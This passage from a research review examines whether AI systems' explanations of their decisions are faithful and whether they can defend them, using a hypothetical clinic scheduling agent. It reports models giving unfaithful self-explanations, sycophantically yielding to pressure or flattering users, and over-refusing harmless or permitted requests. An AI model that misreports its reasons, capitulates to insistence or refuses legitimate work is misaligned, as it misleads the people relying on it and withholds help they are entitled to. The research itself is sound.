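For two models with 8 billion parameters, this correlation rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on one set of questions unlike those in training. A different method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision, and they learned to detect such influences. But when these models had to explain a decision in their own words, they often said that the word had made no difference.

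The gains mostly didn't carry over to other kinds of influence. Training on inserted words gave one model a correlation of only 0.18 when the influence was a remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and didn't help the other model. An agent that had learned to report inserted words might therefore still fail to report the influence of a patient's insurance. The design is also flawed because the researchers identified the influential words before training and didn't check again as the models changed, so part of the improvement may come from decisions shifting to match the old labels. And the method rewards accurate reporting of any influence, good or bad, so a perfectly trained agent could keep favouring insured patients as long as it reported doing so.

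### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its answer may change because of a missing comma. If a tester deletes the facts that an explanation cites, the model may rely instead on what it learned in training, or react to the oddness of the edited text.

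These are good reasons for care, but better experiments can deal with much of the problem. Researchers can account for random variation by running each version many times and comparing probabilities, as in the clinic example. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences show how much an edit disturbs the model regardless of the edit's content, and Mayne and colleagues avoided odd inputs by taking their pairs of cases from real data. For two models, they also estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given the models' inconsistency, and found that most of the unfaithfulness remained after accounting for it.

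Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has access to the process that produces its answers, though the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations suggests it has a little access. Herrewijnen's group recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to assess, and asking whether those arguments help people to act. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and Maria's wasted trip to her doctor shows why.

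### People rationalise too

One objection is that people are no better at stating the reasons they acted on. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they gave reasons about the stockings. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they hadn't chosen. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and explained choices they hadn't made.

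Wu (2026), who describes both experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same thing when people compared answers written by AI. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then justified their choice, but on some trials the screen showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, praised its "specific and accurate information".

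Wu then told 15 language models, in a calm tone, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this when their earlier reasoning was still visible. When only a record of the choice was visible, some models accepted it much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models also abandoned their real choices under open pressure.

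*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points to a similar weakness. Once a model had made a choice, its explanations fitted that choice, whether or not the stated reason had caused it. But when the researchers put a choice and a reason for it in the conversation beforehand, the model reported that reason correctly. Models therefore seem able to report a reason that is already in the conversation, but will also supply one when there is none.

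Several philosophers conclude from the human experiments that it would be unfair to demand more of machines than of people, whose decisions are just as opaque. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that this overlooks what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience commits herself to treating inexperience as a reason for rejection. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she tends to make her later decisions match the reason she gave. That reason may therefore affect later decisions even if it played no part in the first.

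Peters cites follow-ups to the choice experiments. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, false feedback about people's political opinions shifted those opinions, and the shift could last at least a week. This was especially so among people who had given reasons for the opinion they wrongly thought was theirs.

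By contrast, the AI explanation systems Peters has in mind, such as LIME, can't affect the decisions they explain. If a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the explanation system wrongly reports that it relies on age, the error will persist until a human corrects it.

The reply identifies a real difference, but it supports human explanations less than it might seem to. The recruiter's later consistency doesn't make her first explanation true or get the first applicant a job. Self-regulation can also entrench a mistake, as it did for people who stuck with a face they had never picked. Peters argues that people must be fairly good at living up to the reasons they give, because they are seldom accused of inconsistency. But others seldom check. An employer who favours applicants with his own accent can say for years that he hires on ability before anyone counts how many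 of his hires share that accent.

The argument also does not transfer easily to language models. The clinic's agent uses the same model to make the decision and to explain it, and whatever it writes can influence what it does later in the conversation. An experiment could show whether it regulates itself.

### Testing for self-regulation

Such an experiment would start from a decision whose stated reason did no work, such as the agent's decision about Maria. The agent would then handle new patients for whom urgency and insurance pull in different directions, under three conditions:

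- **Own reason.** The agent has just told Maria that urgent patients come first.
- **Another's reason.** The agent sees the same message, but the researchers attribute it to a different system.
- **No reason.** The agent moved Maria without explaining why.

The researchers should measure the effect of urgency on the new decisions as before. If the agent regulates itself, this effect should be larger after its own reason than in either of the other conditions, and the effect of insurance should shrink. If it only copies whatever text is in front of it, the first two conditions should give the same result. The researchers should then repeat the test with patients whose cases look quite unlike Maria's, and in a new conversation, since a person's commitments don't lapse when a conversation ends.

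Existing experiments have used parts of this design. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it was shown that answer as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the tendency disappeared, and the model changed its mind about a third of the time whether or not it could see the answer. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its later assessments of him shifted in the same direction. The shift was larger when the researchers had given it a choice about which essay to write, so the essay's presence in the conversation can't fully explain the shift.

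Both results suggest that models behave differently when they have produced something themselves. But neither study tested whether the model acted on a reason it had given, and sticking to an answer is different from acting on a reason. An agent that regulated itself would sometimes have to reverse its earlier decision. If it has told Maria that urgent patients come first, it should give her slot back when it learns that her case is more urgent. An agent that sticks to its own answers will find grounds for refusing.

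In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models so that what they say about themselves more closely fits what they do. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B said that it wouldn't respond to requests that invoked discrimination, but it complied with an instruction to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. A panel of AI judges scored how well the model's responses fitted its stated rules, and training then changed either the rules or the responses. *Position* (2026) argues for this general approach, which treats faithful self-description as one kind of consistency across a model's outputs.

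Changing the rules produced better descriptions. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests that another model predicted it would refuse from its stated rules, and afterwards it refused 92%. Changing the behaviour is more like what Peters describes. On a standard test of harmful requests, the model's failure rate fell from 15% to 0.5%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The fit between rules and behaviour improved even for categories of request left out of training.

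The researchers, however, made the behaviour consistent by changing the model's parameters. People also learn consistency from others, through upbringing and criticism, but the recruiter can then act on a reason she first gave this morning. Pres and colleagues didn't test whether their model could do this. One could give it a new rule to defend, one its training never covered, and see whether its later decisions changed to match.

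They also found that, without safeguards, a model could satisfy the judges by claiming to follow the rule "be safe" in every situation. That rule is so vague that hardly any behaviour would break it. Even with the safeguards, an outside model predicted the refusals of the version with retrained behaviour less accurately when it saw that version's stated rules than when it saw no rules. If the clinic's agent told every patient that it had "weighed all relevant factors", any decision would fit that reason, so Maria could not hold the agent to it.

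## Defending a justification under challenge

Maria can't look inside the clinic's agent to see whether urgency influenced it, but she can object to what it says and see how it responds. Researchers have begun to do this systematically, reasoning that a system that gives good answers without understanding them should struggle to defend them when challenged.

### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a plan in *Nature* for testing whether language models are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of May's university, their central distinction is between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well only because it was trained on the standard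 dilemmas and what people have written about them. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express.

They therefore want tests that try to expose an imitation. Testers should ask questions that are new to the models, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They should also ask the same question in several forms, since models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. Finally, they should vary the details that matter separately from those that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

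Haas and colleagues think competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. May doesn't believe current systems have it, though he thinks future ones might. Few existing tests could settle whether a model has competence, because most mainly measure whether its judgments match people's, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*.

### The dispute over MoReBench

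In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to grade the reasoning instead. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a sign of care. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. In a case like Maria's, an answer might gain 3 points for noticing that her condition has changed, and lose 3 for advising the clinic to hide its reasons. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked which criteria each answer met. Chiu and colleagues focused on the reasoning that models write before they answer, or on a summary of it where the developer hides the original.

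They tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models' reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logic, which required the reasoning to show how competing considerations bear on one another. Qwen3-235B scored highest on logic (65.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest (26.9%). In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may soon play worse in tournaments. A model's skill at mathematics or coding didn't predict its score. In several families the smaller models scored higher than the largest, perhaps because they write out more of their reasoning.

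Zhu and Lazar replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026) that these scores make models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should cover, while the models had only written an analysis. When they asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists captured 83.6% of the content of the human lists, GPT-5.4's captured 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's captured 89.0%. The same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70.

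This is good evidence that the models know which considerations are relevant. It may also show that the scoring is too generous to long lists, because Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model whose ordinary answers scored 54.4, captured 81.2%. Unlike an answer to Maria, a list can mention everything without saying what matters most.

Zhu and Lazar also criticise the wording of the human criteria. The experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that many of the criteria broke this rule and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checked. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

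Some of the original criteria did combine several requirements. But one of the extra requirements was to explain how a consideration affects the overall reasoning, which is close to what the models had done badly. Part of the gain may therefore come from easier criteria. The two models that rewrote the criteria were also among the 13 whose scores rose. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished them.

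Their remaining argument is about coverage. In the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to have the most to add, the models' lists still had 2.26 times as many unique points (points the other side had missed) as the human lists. Most of this surplus was advice about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. The human lists had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878).

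Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can interpret a score of 60% without knowing how people would do at the same task. Chiu and colleagues collected a little evidence on this. They asked experts to write good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and two sets of these averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This supports the reply, because it suggests that a middling score needn't mean poor reasoning. But the reply doesn't establish that models are competent. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results leave open whether models judge for the right sort of reasons, and that criteria of this kind can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis before it.

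### Picking out what matters

Written dilemmas have the same weakness as Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview, because somebody has already chosen the facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people in two experiments. In each, nearly 600 judges chose the better answer in pairs of answers on five measures. The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas, and every model did at least as well as the human respondents on every measure. For the second, the researchers prepared 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant details.

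On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than lay people at identifying the morally important features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people, and so did professional philosophers. The researchers used only the best human answer to each case, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give.

A year later, much of the same team reached a more hopeful conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories, and asked again. The number of features the models listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same.

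A model could be stable without being accurate, because it would pass even if it overlooked the same feature both times. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and may have made their moral features easier to spot than they are in real life. Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, says in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the test may not distinguish enough between capable models, although a very small model did fail it.

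A model can also identify the right features while something else affects its judgment. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that unrelated, unpleasant stories raised the probability that models would call an action wrong, by as much as 44% in one set of scenarios. In another set, such stories hardly changed which moral values the models' reasoning invoked. If both results hold generally, asking the clinic's agent what matters in Maria's message will not show whether an angry message from the previous patient has affected its decision.

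### The same verdict on different grounds

Models may agree with people about what is wrong but disagree about why. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short cases and, for most types of case, choose the grounds for their verdict from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict about 88% or 89% of the time.

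People and models often gave different grounds for their judgments. In one case, someone asks whether you should pay cash at a toll booth, and the reply is "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the cases about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The principle people named most often in these cases was keeping promises, which the models chose much less often.

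The people also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 1 means choosing exactly the same principles, the average overlap in the cases about duties was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. We therefore shouldn't expect a model to give the same grounds as any particular person. The models as a group tended to choose different principles from the people, which is better evidence of a difference, but the comparison rests on only five people, all from a broadly Central European background. It also covers only the grounds that models state, which may not be the ones that produced their verdicts.

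The right remedy depends on why the act was wrong. If the clinic promised to call Maria and nobody did, an agent that saw this as disrespectful might send a warm apology. One that saw it as a broken promise would realise that she had kept Tuesday morning free because she expected the call, and would try to get her an appointment.

### Questions that fit the argument

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when somebody like Maria objects. It reports how well nine models defended their decisions in 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer.

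Their method uses a catalogue of common patterns of argument compiled by the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues. Each pattern, or "argumentation scheme", comes with critical questions that can defeat the argument. If the clinic's agent appeals to an established rule, the questions include whether the rule covers Maria's case and whether her case is an exception. If it appeals to consequences, they include how likely those consequences are. The objections therefore depend on how the model argues, and it can do well with either a utilitarian or a Kantian argument.

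The test has four phases:

1. The model reasons about the dilemma, gives a verdict and justifies it. The researchers treat the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it as separate texts.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, defending the reasoning and the justification separately.
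4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the defence.

The scoring follows the philosopher Trudy Govier's three criteria for a good argument: its premises should be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The claim that the other patient has a fever could be true and relevant without being enough to put him ahead of Maria. The judges applied each criterion to every answer and to the defence as a whole, giving 1 for not meeting it, 2 for partly meeting it and 3 for fully meeting it. They also noted whether the model held a stable position, but this didn't count towards its quality score.

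A "cell" is one judge's scores for one defence. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 cells. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which ruled out 400, and refusals and errors ruled out 22 more. In 18.2% of the remaining 6,778 cells, the defence failed, meaning it got the lowest score on at least one criterion. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and human reviewers settled the disagreements.

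| Model | Average quality (0 to 1) | Cells failed | Stability of position (0 to 1) | Same scheme before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
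| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 account for 67.8% of all failures. Some of Llama's failures are due to the test, because Llama often ignored the required format and the judges then scored the wrong text. Claude's average quality was ordinary, but in 51.1% of its cells the defence as a whole didn't support its conclusion well enough. Hardly any model ever failed on relevance. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps".

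Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis is false, because the models' arguments didn't collapse when somebody questioned the steps. This is fair, but it rules out only a shallow imitation. The questions are standard, and a model could imitate the many answers people have written to similar ones. The models also faced just one set of questions, with no follow-up. In the exchange about Maria's record, the agent had a reply to her first objection and got stuck only on her second. Henselmans and colleagues add that, in another study, the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts as agents were coherent, so a model that can defend a verdict may still be unable to stick to it.

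### Reasoning and later justification

The models defended the reasoning they wrote before the verdict slightly better than the justification they gave afterwards. This held for every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly all scores were close to the maximum. The differences were small, at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. One explanation is that models write justifications for readers, and so leave out the drawbacks and trade-offs that a good defence needs. Another is that models could see both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending their justification. The experiment can't separate these explanations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "reasoning" was only a summary from the developer, which may misdescribe the original.

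Each model that could be compared used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Most arguments in both the reasoning and the justifications weighed an action against values, but arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and about 16% of the justifications. Some of the differences may be noise, because a single judge sorted the arguments and some texts fit several schemes. If they are real, someone who reads only the justification may attack an argument that played no part in the reasoning. For example, Maria could use her one message to dispute what would happen to the other patient when the agent had reasoned from a rule.

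Both judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were among the nine models that Henselmans and colleagues tested, so each helped to mark its own work. GPT-5.4 came first, although the judges rarely disagreed about its defences. Claude came last, so favouritism can't explain its result. The two judges failed Claude's defences for insufficient support about equally often, but they disagreed about whether a defence had failed in 29% of Claude's cases. Judges from other model families would make the ranking more trustworthy.

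### Giving ground

This ranking also depends on whether backing down counts as losing. A defence that narrows its claim under questioning tends to get a low mark for sufficiency, so the table may partly rank the models by how confident they sound. Similarly, studies in which AI systems debate one another treat it as noise when a debater concedes a position, even one that is demonstrably false. Yet the researchers chose these dilemmas because neither side is clearly right, and an honest speaker might well become less sure after hearing a good objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt, with phrases such as "I think" or "unclear", in 34.8% of its defences, compared with 17.4% for the other models.

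Justifying oneself to a person who has a claim may require conceding a point. Henselmans and colleagues draw on Habermas's view that justification needs actual discussion with the people affected, who could accept or refuse a concession. Nobody in these 200 dilemmas could do that. The clinic's agent was right to withdraw its statement about the other patient, because defending it, however skillfully, would have treated Maria worse.

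A speaker who concedes says which claim they are giving up and what follows from that, so the listener knows what the speaker is still committed to. A speaker who evades stops defending a claim without withdrawing it. Suppose the agent had answered that urgency can be complex and may depend on many factors. Maria would have learned nothing about whether she might get her slot back.

Most of what the nine models did looks more like evasion. Only 2.1% of the cells got the lowest score for stability, meaning the model had contradicted or abandoned its argument. Phrases such as "you're right" or "on reflection" were missing from 96.7% of the defences. After the questions, the models usually added qualifications without taking anything back. Henselmans and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their scoring whether a particular qualification was warranted.

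### Pressure and evidence

An agent could also concede too easily. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a model does nothing wrong by changing its answer in response to a user. Sycophancy about facts occurs when the model gives the user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eight models facing moral dilemmas, similarly treats yielding and resisting as two results of the same belief-updating process.

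Insistence alone is enough to make many models change their answers. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, and a false counterclaim changed between 15% and 34%. OpenAI's o3, which did best on single questions, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 18% of trials.

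Such figures need a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason at all. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to supply one. The researchers insert a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, for instance that a man did wrong when he baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user then either disagrees or says something neutral. The extra effect of the disagreement is

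capitulation = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | user says something neutral)

After the first stage of its training, the small open model OLMo-3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time when it received a neutral remark. If it had changed its verdict 60% of the time when it met disagreement, only the additional 14 percentage points would have been capitulation.

Models can be sycophantic even when nobody has objected. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's behaviour differently when replying to those people than when assessing it independently. Models that had called an action wrong often didn't say so to the person who had done it. A careless concession can also spread when a model acts as an agent. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) warns that a model may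 carry an unchecked claim into later steps. If a patient wrongly insisted that a nurse had already approved the change, the clinic's agent might accept this and cancel somebody else's appointment.

Making models less willing to change their answers would be a poor way to reduce sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* notes that weakening sycophancy inside a model may also make it less responsive to information it ought to use. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that even telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. Some models are already too rigid in other ways. In a study Lazar describes, OpenAI's GPT models refused to help people get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules almost as often as they refused requests they had good grounds to refuse.

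The clinic could test its agent by varying evidence and insistence separately. Maria might report a new symptom or just repeat her complaint, either calmly or angrily. An agent that responds to reasons should reconsider when she reports a new symptom, and her anger should make little difference. A sycophantic agent would give way when she is angry, and a rigid one would never give way.

The definition of sycophancy needs care because Maria's word is sometimes the evidence. When she says she can't climb her stairs, she offers no documents, but she is best placed to know. If she says the clinic's policy is to fill slots in order of booking, her word has no special authority, and the agent can look the policy up. Insisting that the policy is unfair to people who get worse after they book doesn't settle whether it is, but she bears the burden of the policy, and the agent needs to hear from her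 what that burden is to weigh it properly.

Haas and colleagues propose testing a model for sycophancy by disputing its answer to see whether it holds firm. Henselmans and colleagues observe that this works only if the tester already knows the appropriate answer, which nobody does in a real dilemma. They therefore want tests that give a system a role and include the people its decision affects, so that scoring would distinguish warranted concessions, which count in the system's favour, from sycophantic ones, which count against it.

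### Winning people over

Including those people wouldn't be enough if their acceptance were the only measure, because a system might persuade them to accept a poor justification. Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that leading models now persuade people better than prepared expert debaters do.

One safeguard is to ask the agent to defend the opposite decision to a different group of patients in the same position. If both groups are equally convinced, their acceptance is weak evidence of which decision was right. Lazar thinks that current models can easily produce an ad hoc justification for either side of a problem, and that coherence across many judgments would give people more confidence that a justification reflects what drives the model's decisions.

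His group tested a simple form of coherence by having models choose between pairs of statements while steadily improving one statement in each pair. A coherent model should choose the improving statement at least as often after each change as before it. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained to be an assistant. The test measures stated preferences between rather arbitrary options, so it doesn't show whether a model that has defended a decision to one patient will apply the same reasons to the next.

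## Machines designed to justify what they do, and how people respond

The clinic's agent uses the same language model to decide and to explain, and nothing in its design makes the explanation reflect how the decision was made. Some researchers have tried to connect the two by designing systems that choose actions according to explicit norms or reasons and then report the ones they used.

### Justified agency

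In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) describes a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic law or politeness. Langley wants machines that can justify their actions in this way, even after breaking a serious norm.

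Langley hypothesises that any system with two abilities, explainable agency and normative agency, can also justify itself with no extra machinery. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible. Langley reasons that a norm can work inside a planning program much as a goal does. For example, a robot programmed to reach a door quickly and stay off the neighbour's lawn could cite either aim to explain its path. Norms may turn out to need richer explanations than goals, so Langley proposes testing the hypothesis on a simulated city driver.

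Such a system would have to record the options it considered and why it preferred one of them, find the right record when somebody asks, and put it into words. Langley rejects plausible stories a system makes up afterwards, and therefore also opaque policies learned from large datasets. An agent that runs on a language model would fail this requirement however well it writes.

The hypothesis leaves out something Maria needs, because neither of Langley's definitions requires a system to let an objection count against its decision. Suppose the driver forced a motorist off the road, and she tells him that an ambulance had been two minutes away. In his place, a system with Langley's two abilities could repeat what it had believed and which norm it had put first. To answer her, it would also have to let what she says count against its decision.

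### From a rule to a sentence

Daniel Kasenberg and colleagues built a system of roughly this kind in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*. Their test case is a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, though it could leave with both without paying. It has a rule to bring back as much as it can and a stronger rule against stealing.

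The system states its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what happens over time. The rule against stealing is

⟨*o*⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

Here *o* stands for any object in the shop, **G** means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". So the robot must never leave while holding something it hasn't bought. The angle brackets make each stolen object count as a separate violation. The robot's main options compare as follows.

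| What the robot does | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and takes the glasses too | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Because the rule against stealing has priority, the robot compares thefts first and uses the last column only to break ties. No number of extra objects could make up for a theft, so the robot buys the glasses. Sarma thinks norms require this sort of boundary, although here a programmer has written it in by hand.

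To express the rule in English, the program rewrites it step by step:

1. It reads the angle brackets as "for every object".
2. It moves the "not" to the front. The rule now denies that there is any object for which the robot eventually leaves while holding it unbought.
3. It makes the action the main verb and attaches the other conditions to it: "I eventually leave the store while holding *o*, which I have not bought."
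4. It replaces *o* with "any thing", drops "eventually", which English speakers usually leave out, and applies the "not".

When someone asks the robot about its rules, the program adds "must", and the robot answers, "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

To answer a "why" question, the program compares what the robot did with what it could have done instead. If the customer asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, the program finds that the robot could have done so only by taking the glasses without paying, and the robot replies that this would have broken a more important rule. If the customer asks why it bought the glasses, the program finds that buying the watch would have been just as good, and the robot replies that it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking a more important rule. In such cases, language models often give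 a reason even when there was none.

The same formulas select the action and generate the answer, so the stated reason can't easily differ from the real one. But this works only in a small, predictable world where the robot can predict exactly what each action will lead to, and its rules must have a fairly simple form. The customer can question the robot but can't persuade it that its rules are ranked wrongly, though Kasenberg and colleagues hope that later systems will revise their rules through such conversations.

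### Rules that can be overridden

A strict ranking suits theft better than appointments. Urgent patients should usually come before those who booked first, but a slight difference in urgency might not justify cancelling an appointment made months ago. The philosopher John Horty models reasons with defaults, rules that support a conclusion unless something defeats them. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he observes that people ordinarily talk about reasons, rather than proofs or probabilities, when they deliberate and justify. He suggests that this might be more than a convenient shorthand.

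In Maria's case there could be two defaults:

- *d*₁: the other patient is more urgent → move Maria
- *d*₂: Maria booked first → don't move Maria

Both default rules apply because their premises are true, but their conclusions conflict. If *d*₁ has priority, it defeats *d*₂ and the system moves Maria. If neither has priority, each conclusion is defensible and there is a dilemma. Some defaults are about other defaults. For instance, a further rule can switch *d*₁ off if the other patient's record contains a typing error.

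Graff gives a harder example in *A Numeric Default Reasoning System as a Framework for Ethical AI*, a paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). A self-driving car must either hit two pedestrians who have crossed against a red light or swerve into a guardrail and injure its passenger. The number of pedestrians is a reason to rank the harm to them higher, and their crossing against the light is arguably a reason to rank it lower. Horty's logic supports either choice until somebody ranks those two reasons as well.

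Graff's paper objects that this logic can't add reasons up. Suppose keeping a promise would upset two of your friends. The promise might outweigh upsetting either friend alone but not both. Horty's logic can reach that result only if someone writes a separate rule for the combination and ranks it above the promise. Ten weak reasons can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a designer might have to consider every one.

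### Maria's case in numbers

Graff's solution, numeric default logic, gives a number to each proposition and each rule. Writing *v* for the value of an input and *w* for the weight of its connection, the two basic equations are

value of a conclusion = *g*(*v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + …)

value of a rule = *g*(*v*₁*w*₁ × *v*₂*w*₂ × …)

where *g* is a function that the designer chooses for each item. Reasons for and against a conclusion add up. Considerations that change how much a reason counts multiply its strength instead. An "attenuator" multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, an "intensifier" by a number above 1, and a "disabler" by 0.

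The numbers below are invented, but the calculation follows Graff's equations, with *g* leaving the values of the ordinary reasons unchanged. The system accepts the conclusion that Maria should keep her slot if the total is above 0.05 and rejects it if the total is below −0.05. Otherwise it draws no conclusion, and the clinic could leave the decision to a nurse.

| What the agent learns | Other patient's need | Maria's need | Maria booked first | Maria can't get a lift next week | Total | Result |
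|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's records | −0.80 | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | Move her |
| Maria has got worse | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | Move her |
| Her sister, who drives her, will be away next week | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.15 | Keep her slot |
| The clinic can send a car for her next week | −0.80 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | Move her |
| A hospital nearby can see the other patient on Tuesday | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | Keep her slot |

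In the third row, none of Maria's reasons comes close to the other patient's 0.80, but together they reach 0.95. The offer of a car is a disabler because it removes one of Maria's reasons for staying without being a reason to move her. The hospital is an attenuator because it makes the other patient, who is just as ill, need this slot less. Graff calculates an attenuator's effect as 1 − tanh(*x*), where tanh is a standard curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as *x* grows, so an *x* of 0.55 gives a multiplier of about one half.

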